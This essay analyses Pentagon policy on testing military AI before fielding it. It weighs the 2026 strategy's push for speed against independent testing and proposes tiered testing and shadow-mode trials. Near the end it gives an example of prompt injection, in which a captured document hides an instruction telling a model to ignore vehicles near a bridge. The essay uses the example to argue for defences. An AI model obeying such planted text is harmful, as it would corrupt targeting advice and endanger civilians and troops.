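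National security agencies used to have comparable rules. President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 came with a framework that required agencies to test high-impact AI in a realistic setting. Trump's order of June 2026 rescinded that memorandum and its guidance. The White House asked for a replacement policy within 90 days, consistent with M-25-21 to the extent appropriate, and for standard methods of testing AI within 120 days. White House officials review the methods first, and the order allows some to stay secret. The order demands "rigorous" measures, including testing, but agencies won't know what counts as a pass until they see the replacements.

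Britain's Ministry of Defence put its main rules for AI into one document, JSP 936, in November 2024. Its first part is binding within the ministry and covers AI in any role, from logistics to weapons, which avoids the American problem of a product that none of several separate rules clearly covers. A team must assess a project's risks, plan how to test and verify the AI throughout its life, and refer the riskiest projects to senior officials or ministers. Each major defence organisation names a senior officer responsible for AI. But Britain has no equivalent of the American operational test office, which must by law send Congress its own verdict on a weapon, so outsiders are less likely to learn that a British test went badly.

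NATO leaves most testing to its members. In 2021 they agreed that AI should have well-defined uses and be tested for those uses throughout its life, under NATO's procedures or their own. A country that neglects this principle faces no penalty. NATO must decide how to test the AI it buys for its own headquarters. It bought Maven quickly, which left little time for an independent trial before the contract.

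### A language model 30 days after its release

Suppose a headquarters uses a language model on the Pentagon's network to summarise intelligence reports for its planners, and the developer releases a new version on 1 December 2026. Under the January strategy, the Pentagon aims to give staff the latest models within 30 days of release, which in this case means by 31 December.

The laws on major weapons don't apply to a subscription to a model that summarises reports, because it is not a major weapon programme. Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply either, because the model does not control weapons. The manual on AI testing excludes generative models. If the Pentagon buys access as a service, the need for an operational test depends on whether the summaries affect what troops can do in the field. An official could argue that they do, but could just as easily classify the work as office support.

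A new version of an AI model needs security approval. ChatGPT went through months of security testing before it joined GenAI.mil, but an update to a model already on the platform may need only a check of what has changed. Trump's June order also tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The order doesn't define a material change, and an official can approve one without measuring how the model performs. Depending on the contract, the vendor may also have to update its documents on truthfulness and neutrality.

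Section 1533 will probably cover the platform, which has far more than 500 users. But the deadline for assessing it is 13 months after this release, and nothing requires the Pentagon to wait for that assessment.

The new version can therefore reach the planners without anyone comparing its summaries with the old version's. If the headquarters starts using the model to propose targets, the case for an operational test becomes much stronger, but the directive still doesn't apply as long as people select the targets. It would apply if engineers connected the model to a drone and let it choose what to attack. The drone would then need realistic tests and, in most cases, the senior reviews, and it would have to be tested again with each new version of the model.

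A headquarters could run a useful comparison of the old and new versions within the 30 days, though no rule clearly requires it. Suppose its analysts have 1,000 questions about old reports, with answers they have never published, and 100 of them ask for the coordinates of a place. The old version gets 90% of both kinds right. The new one gets 95% of the general questions right but only 70% of the coordinates. The overall score rises from 90% to 92.5%, so a vendor could honestly advertise an improvement, but planners would get three times as many wrong coordinates. Four analysts could mark both sets of answers in about a day, at a minute per answer.

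## The case for fielding AI before testing is complete

Pentagon leaders have a serious argument for wanting new models to reach users this quickly. They think the United States is in a race to use military AI, so getting a useful tool a year late may do more harm than getting a faulty one on time. They can accept that testing is useful and still believe that the harm from waiting for it to finish usually outweighs the benefit.

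### The January 2026 strategy

In the AI strategy memo that Secretary Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) argues that commercial AI is improving so fast that the military can't rely on models that are "months or years old". Hegseth's main principle is "speed wins", and he adds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define "alignment", which could mean making a model do what people intend, as AI researchers use the word, or agreement between offices, as managers use it.

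The strategy begins with seven "pace-setting projects", each under one accountable leader who must demonstrate progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. Military users had to give a first demonstration within six months, by 9 July. The Pentagon's AI office must arrange with vendors to deploy new models within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this ability as a primary criterion when choosing a model.

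Funding will depend mainly on the AI office's figures for how much people use an AI system and how much it affects their missions. Officials will also review the budgets of exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI.

Hegseth names test and evaluation, along with security approvals, contracting and hiring, in a passage about eliminating "blockers". This could mean either that testing blocks progress or that something is blocking the tests, but the sentence goes on to condemn policies that "inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests the first meaning. In a speech at SpaceX that month, Hegseth said the Pentagon now treated barriers in these areas as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in law. On its face, that power covers the AI test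 manual and the directive on autonomous weapons, but not the laws on testing major weapons.

The strategy combines early fielding with user feedback and experiments. Hegseth wants troops to try AI early, give feedback "within days not years" and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. He also told the AI office to set criteria for robust experiments.

Mike Brown, a former head of the Pentagon's innovation unit, said he was "very enthused" about the combination of recent reforms, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*. But in the same article, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, asked how the military would check that an AI system's results were accurate, and whether it would have to test the system separately before using it for decisions.

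### What the seven projects had shown by late 2026

| Project | Aim | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Give all staff access to commercial models | Wide use |
| Swarm Forge | Find new ways to fight with AI-enabled drones | An attack by four drones on inflatable tanks, and a claim of fielding within 90 days |
| Agent Network | Use AI agents in planning and targeting | A launch in June, with the first targeting agents due within a year |
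| Ender's Foundry | Improve simulations with AI | Little beyond the aim |
| Open Arsenal | Turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons within hours | Little beyond the aim |
| Project Grant | Make deterrence more active and its results easier to interpret | Little beyond the aim |
| Enterprise Agents | Write a playbook for AI agents in office work | Little beyond the aim |

Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) described only one project, GenAI.mil, as already rolled out in May. *Organization*, a web page of the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), later reported that GenAI.mil had a million users and nearly 40 million prompts, or about 40 per user.

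In a January demonstration for Swarm Forge, troops at Camp Blanding in Florida sent four small drones, some carrying explosives, towards a column of inflatable tanks. Officials called it the first "kinetic drone swarm" on American soil, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* (2026). The troops showed that they could launch such an attack, but only against targets that couldn't hide, jam radio links or shoot back.

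The AI office (CDAO) set harder conditions for later trials. In *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026), it asked companies to show at least four drones, controlled by several vendors' software, working together with poor or no communications. It planned trials every quarter and wanted complete packages, including tactics, ready for units within 90 days. The office chose 25 companies for a trial in June but does not appear to have published the results. It says that it has already taken new drone capabilities from development to use by trained operators in 90 days, but that claim doesn't include a hit rate.

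The Pentagon launched Agent Network two weeks before the six-month deadline. Its agents search intelligence and other military systems and give commanders options "within seconds", according to *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026). The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and operational evaluation, and said people would still make targeting decisions.

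When the AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November, its head, Cameron Stanley, said, "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes" (Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026)). That is true of GenAI.mil, but outsiders have little evidence for most of the other projects. Vincent reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) that the office removed basic details of its priorities and structure from its website, and that spokespersons would not confirm who directs Maven. The monthly reports to senior officials may contain better evidence, but the Pentagon does not appear to publish them.

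### The argument in five premises

The case for fielding first depends on roughly these claims:

1. Delay costs more than faults do.
2. Testing is a main cause of delay.
3. Use in the field reveals faults sooner than formal tests do.
4. Developers can correct software faults quickly.
5. The Pentagon can reverse commitments that it makes early.

Hegseth doesn't set out the argument this way. The claims depend on each other, though a supporter could drop one if the others were strong enough. If testing causes little delay, skipping it saves little time, and a fault that is easy to correct can still do a lot of damage if nobody notices it.

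### Does delay cost more than faults?

Congress's auditors agree that delay is harmful. In its June 2026 report on waste, GAO points out that troops have to use older, less capable equipment for every month a new weapon is late. Eight major Navy shipbuilding programmes expect to miss their contracted delivery dates, and five have one or more ships running at least 42 months late. Delays to the Air Force's new tanker also force the Pentagon to spend money keeping 40- or 50-year-old tankers flying, which leaves less for fixing the new ones.

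Predator was worth fielding early despite its faults. Similarly, a unit that faces drone attacks every night might prefer an interceptor that hits half its targets now to one that hits 90% next year.

But early delivery is valuable only if the product is better than what troops already have, and the Army's augmented-reality headset was not. The Army ordered the headsets before the main operational test, and the makers produced nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions. GAO reports that these will go into storage, apart from some that the Army may use for testing, so soldiers gained almost nothing from the early order.

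A faulty product can also be worse than none. The Army wants AI agents that read data from its network sensors and automatically act against attackers. An Army official quoted in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (Harper, 2026) worries that an enemy could attack the agents themselves, leaving the Army more exposed than before.

Delaying an office tool will often do more harm than fielding it before testing is complete. If a writing assistant invents a sentence, the employee can usually delete it, but employees who wait a year for the assistant lose whatever time it would have saved them. This reasoning is much weaker for a tool that suggests targets, since its mistakes can kill civilians or friendly troops. An army that already has a reasonably good way to find targets also loses less by waiting.

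### Does testing cause the delay?

In its 2025 assessment of 106 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes, GAO found that the average time major programmes expected to need to deliver a first capability had grown by 18 months since the previous year's assessment. GAO also examined seven former middle-tier programmes that had started with immature technology. None had anything ready for production or fielding when its time on that pathway ended.

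In a 2026 report based mainly on its work since 2022, GAO blames wasted time and money on weak "business cases", meaning that programmes start without a sound match between the need, technology, design, money and time available. Officials hurry to sign large contracts to avoid losing the funds to another programme. The Navy, for example, committed to six frigates, under options worth over $3.4 billion, before it had finished the basic design. In November 2025 it stopped work on four of them.

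These figures don't separate out the time programmes spend on testing, so they don't prove that testing causes little delay. GAO has elsewhere linked testing problems to late deliveries. Still, a six-month operational test would take up about 4% of a 12-year programme. If the test reveals a fault that takes engineers another year to repair, the fault explains that year better than the test does.

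The premise is more plausible for AI software, which the Pentagon could otherwise deliver in weeks. Courtney (2026), a US Navy officer, writes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the Army, Navy and Air Force routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks. That is too slow to meet the 30-day target for new models.

The services also repeat one another's work. Courtney imagines that the Air Force has certified an AI tool that monitors aircraft engines, and that the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines. The Navy's testers would not have to accept or even read the Air Force's evidence. The Army adds a step, because approval for its office network doesn't automatically cover devices in the field.

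Approvals delay AI, but much of the delay comes from security reviews and duplicated tests, not from operational tests with troops and a live opponent. The services could save time by agreeing on what counts as good evidence and accepting each other's results. The Barrier Removal Board can help with individual cases, but Courtney notes that it doesn't set up a standing process for one service to accept a model that another has approved.

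### Does use in the field reveal faults sooner?

Formal tests can't cover everything users will do. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, warns that testers may be unable to collect enough data and that AI often fails in unexpected ways. Field use is more varied than testing, and it revealed Maven's weakness in changing weather and Patriot's timing error.

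How soon users meet a fault depends on how often they use the product. Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 uses. Staff who use an office assistant 100,000 times a day will meet it about ten times on the first day. If a missile-defence system fires 50 times a year, its crews will meet it about once in 200 years. Testers may find the fault sooner than crews would if it depends on particular conditions, such as two missiles crossing in the radar's view, because they can simulate those conditions hundreds of times.

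Users also have to recognise the fault when it happens. Someone who has read a report can see that the AI's summary of it is wrong, but users of our vehicle finder can't see which trucks it missed.

A rival can also make early field results misleading. If a rival discovers that a paint pattern hides trucks from the tool, the rival has a good reason to keep this secret until a war. The tool could then work well for years in patrols and exercises but fail in the war.

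Formal tests can also miss such a trick. Kapusta and colleagues describe how a security team might check a robot for ordinary software weaknesses and a safety team might check its mechanics, and both might approve it without anyone trying to fool its AI with altered images. But a test team can add that attack to its plan, while users who wait for faults to appear will discover the weakness only when an enemy exploits it.

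### Can developers correct the faults quickly?

Developers can send a corrected program to thousands of computers in an hour, but the Army would have to replace the barrel on every howitzer to correct a flaw in its design. At the companies GAO cites as models, engineers finish the hardware for a basic product and add functions later through software updates.

Large software projects can still be very slow. The Space Force spent over 13 years and more than $7 billion on a new control system for GPS satellites, which GAO calls "software-centric". The Space Force cancelled the system in April 2026 because it had little confidence that the system would deliver enough in time. As a result, some satellites already in orbit can't fully use their most advanced functions.

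Errors in AI are harder to fix than errors in ordinary software, where an engineer can often find the faulty lines and rewrite them. When a trained model mistakes a snowy truck for a bush, no single line of code is at fault. The developer has to retrain the model or add a safeguard around it, and the change may make something else worse. A team that wants to make corrections quickly must also be able to test quickly, or it won't know whether a correction worked.

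The buyer may not control when faults are fixed either. A headquarters that rents a general-purpose model has to wait for the vendor to correct it, and a drone at the front may have no connection for receiving updates. These are small problems for office software on a good network, because staff can work without it for a day, but a crew that discovers a fault during an attack may not be able to wait that long.

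### Can the Pentagon reverse an early commitment?

The strategy includes one useful measure for making commitments reversible. The Department of War requires managers who buy AI to insist on modular designs, documented well enough for another company to replace a part without the main contractor's help. In theory, a monthly subscription is even easier to end.

GAO supports much of this approach. The successful companies it studied try products with users early, review each product's prospects at least every six months and stop weak projects before they become expensive. But they hold back their largest investments until they have validated the design of a basic product. GAO therefore disagrees with the strategy mainly about large commitments, which it wants made only after there is evidence of progress.

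The Pentagon has a poor record of stopping programs in time. The Space Force took 13 years to cancel the satellite control system, and the Army made three attempts at its headset. AI subscriptions don't leave hardware in storage, but they can still be hard to end, as the Pentagon found with Claude.

Funding tools according to how much they are used could make this worse, because a popular tool gets more money and more users. A unit could keep the decision reversible by doing one exercise every few months without the tool and recording how much longer the work takes.

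The Pentagon can cancel its subscription to an AI model, but it can't undo the harm if the model has already revealed a secret or recommended a strike that hit the wrong building.

### Fielding now or testing for six months

Suppose the Army has an AI tool that predicts which truck parts will fail, so that mechanics can order them early. If the tool works, it saves $2 million a month. There is a 30% chance that a serious fault in the tool leads mechanics to order the wrong parts, at a cost of $5 million a month. Mechanics notice after two months, when their shelves are full of parts they don't need, and the Army switches the tool off for one month while developers correct it.

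The Army could instead test the tool for six months before anyone uses it. The test costs $3 million, and the example assumes that it finds every serious fault and leaves time to correct it. Over the first year, the results are:

| Choice | No serious fault (70%) | Serious fault (30%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field now; mechanics notice the fault after two months | +$24 million | +$8 million | +$19.2 million |
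| Test for six months, then field | +$9 million | +$9 million | +$9 million |
| Field now; nobody notices the fault that year | +$24 million | −$60 million | −$1.2 million |

Fielding now is $10.2 million better than testing first if mechanics notice the fault after two months, and $10.2 million worse if nobody notices it that year. Testing first becomes the better choice if the fault stays hidden for more than about seven months. That could easily happen if the tool failed to order parts that the trucks needed, because mechanics might blame the supplier for the shortage.

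If mechanics would notice a serious fault within two months, fielding the tool now remains the better choice unless the chance of such a fault is above about 94%. The Army therefore doesn't need to be confident that the tool works, as long as it is confident that someone would notice a fault quickly.

The size of the harm can also reverse the result. If it still takes two months to notice the fault, testing first is better if the fault costs more than $22 million a month. For a weapon, the main worry may be a single disaster. If fielding now adds a 1% chance of a disaster that the test would have prevented, the $10.2 million advantage disappears if the disaster would cost more than about $1 billion. The loss of one large warship could cost more than that.

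Supporters of early fielding can fairly reply that six months is too long for the test. If the Army could run an equally good test in one month for the same $3 million, testing first would bring an expected $19 million, almost the same as fielding immediately. Faster tests would therefore provide nearly all the benefit of skipping them, with much less risk from hidden faults.

### Testing in proportion to the harm

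Critics of the present policy have different objections. When Hegseth cut the staff of the operational test office in 2025, a former senior defence official said the cut was unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the services do the tests themselves. The official would have worried more about a change in testing standards, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*. The Barrier Removal Board can now waive some of those standards case by case, though the services still have their own testers.

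Defenders of independent testing can accept small early trials and still insist on an outside judgement before a large order. Unlike independent testers, the people running a pace-setting project have to show progress every month, which gives them a reason to describe a doubtful result as a success.

A more radical position is that general-purpose models are unfit for targeting, however quickly the Pentagon tests them. Since such a model can receive almost any request, no set of test questions can represent everything it might do. Kapusta and colleagues note that usually no formal theory guarantees how a modern model will behave. An enemy can also plant text that the model will read. For example, a captured document might contain a hidden instruction to ignore all vehicles near a certain bridge. Courtney lists this kind of attack, called "prompt injection", among the threats that Congress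 has told the Pentagon to address.

The Pentagon could reply that human analysts also make mistakes, and that testers can measure a model on one narrow task. This reply is good if the model summarises reports that an analyst also reads, but much weaker if it chooses targets, because the enemy will look for inputs the testers did not try. If the Pentagon narrows the task enough to test the model thoroughly, a model built only for that task may be safer to buy.

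Kapusta and colleagues propose a middle course intended to speed up fielding. Developers first identify how a system could cause harm. They then build an "assurance case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system will do its job within a defined scope without unacceptable risk. They also plan how to keep that argument valid after fielding, with new checks at intervals or when something changes. Existing safety and security tests can serve as evidence, so developers don't have to repeat them. A system doesn't have to be free of risk, but someone must decide which risks are acceptable, and for dangerous systems that person shouldn't be the project's leader.

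Courtney also recommends certification in tiers, and wants testers to include deliberate attacks on the AI in operational tests. One way to match the testing to the harm would be:

| Use | Harm from a serious fault | Before use | During use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails | Wasted time or embarrassment | A security check and a day of sample tasks | User reports and occasional checks |
| Ordering truck parts | Trucks out of service | A trial on last year's records | A limit on each order, and monthly comparison with actual breakdowns |
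| Suggesting targets | Deaths of civilians or friendly troops | An independent test with typical users and a live opponent | Blind checks of random samples, and a new test for each version |

Agent Network could also run in "shadow mode" before commanders rely on it. For three months, the agents would receive real intelligence and suggest targets, while the staff did their usual work without seeing the suggestions. Reviewers would then compare the two lists of targets without knowing which was which. If the staff had found 200 real targets and the agents had missed 60 of them, the Pentagon would learn this without risking a strike on the agents' advice. The staff can miss targets too, so reviewers should also search a random sample of the intelligence themselves. Testers would still need an exercise to learn how commanders react to the agents' advice, because commanders don't see it in shadow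 mode.
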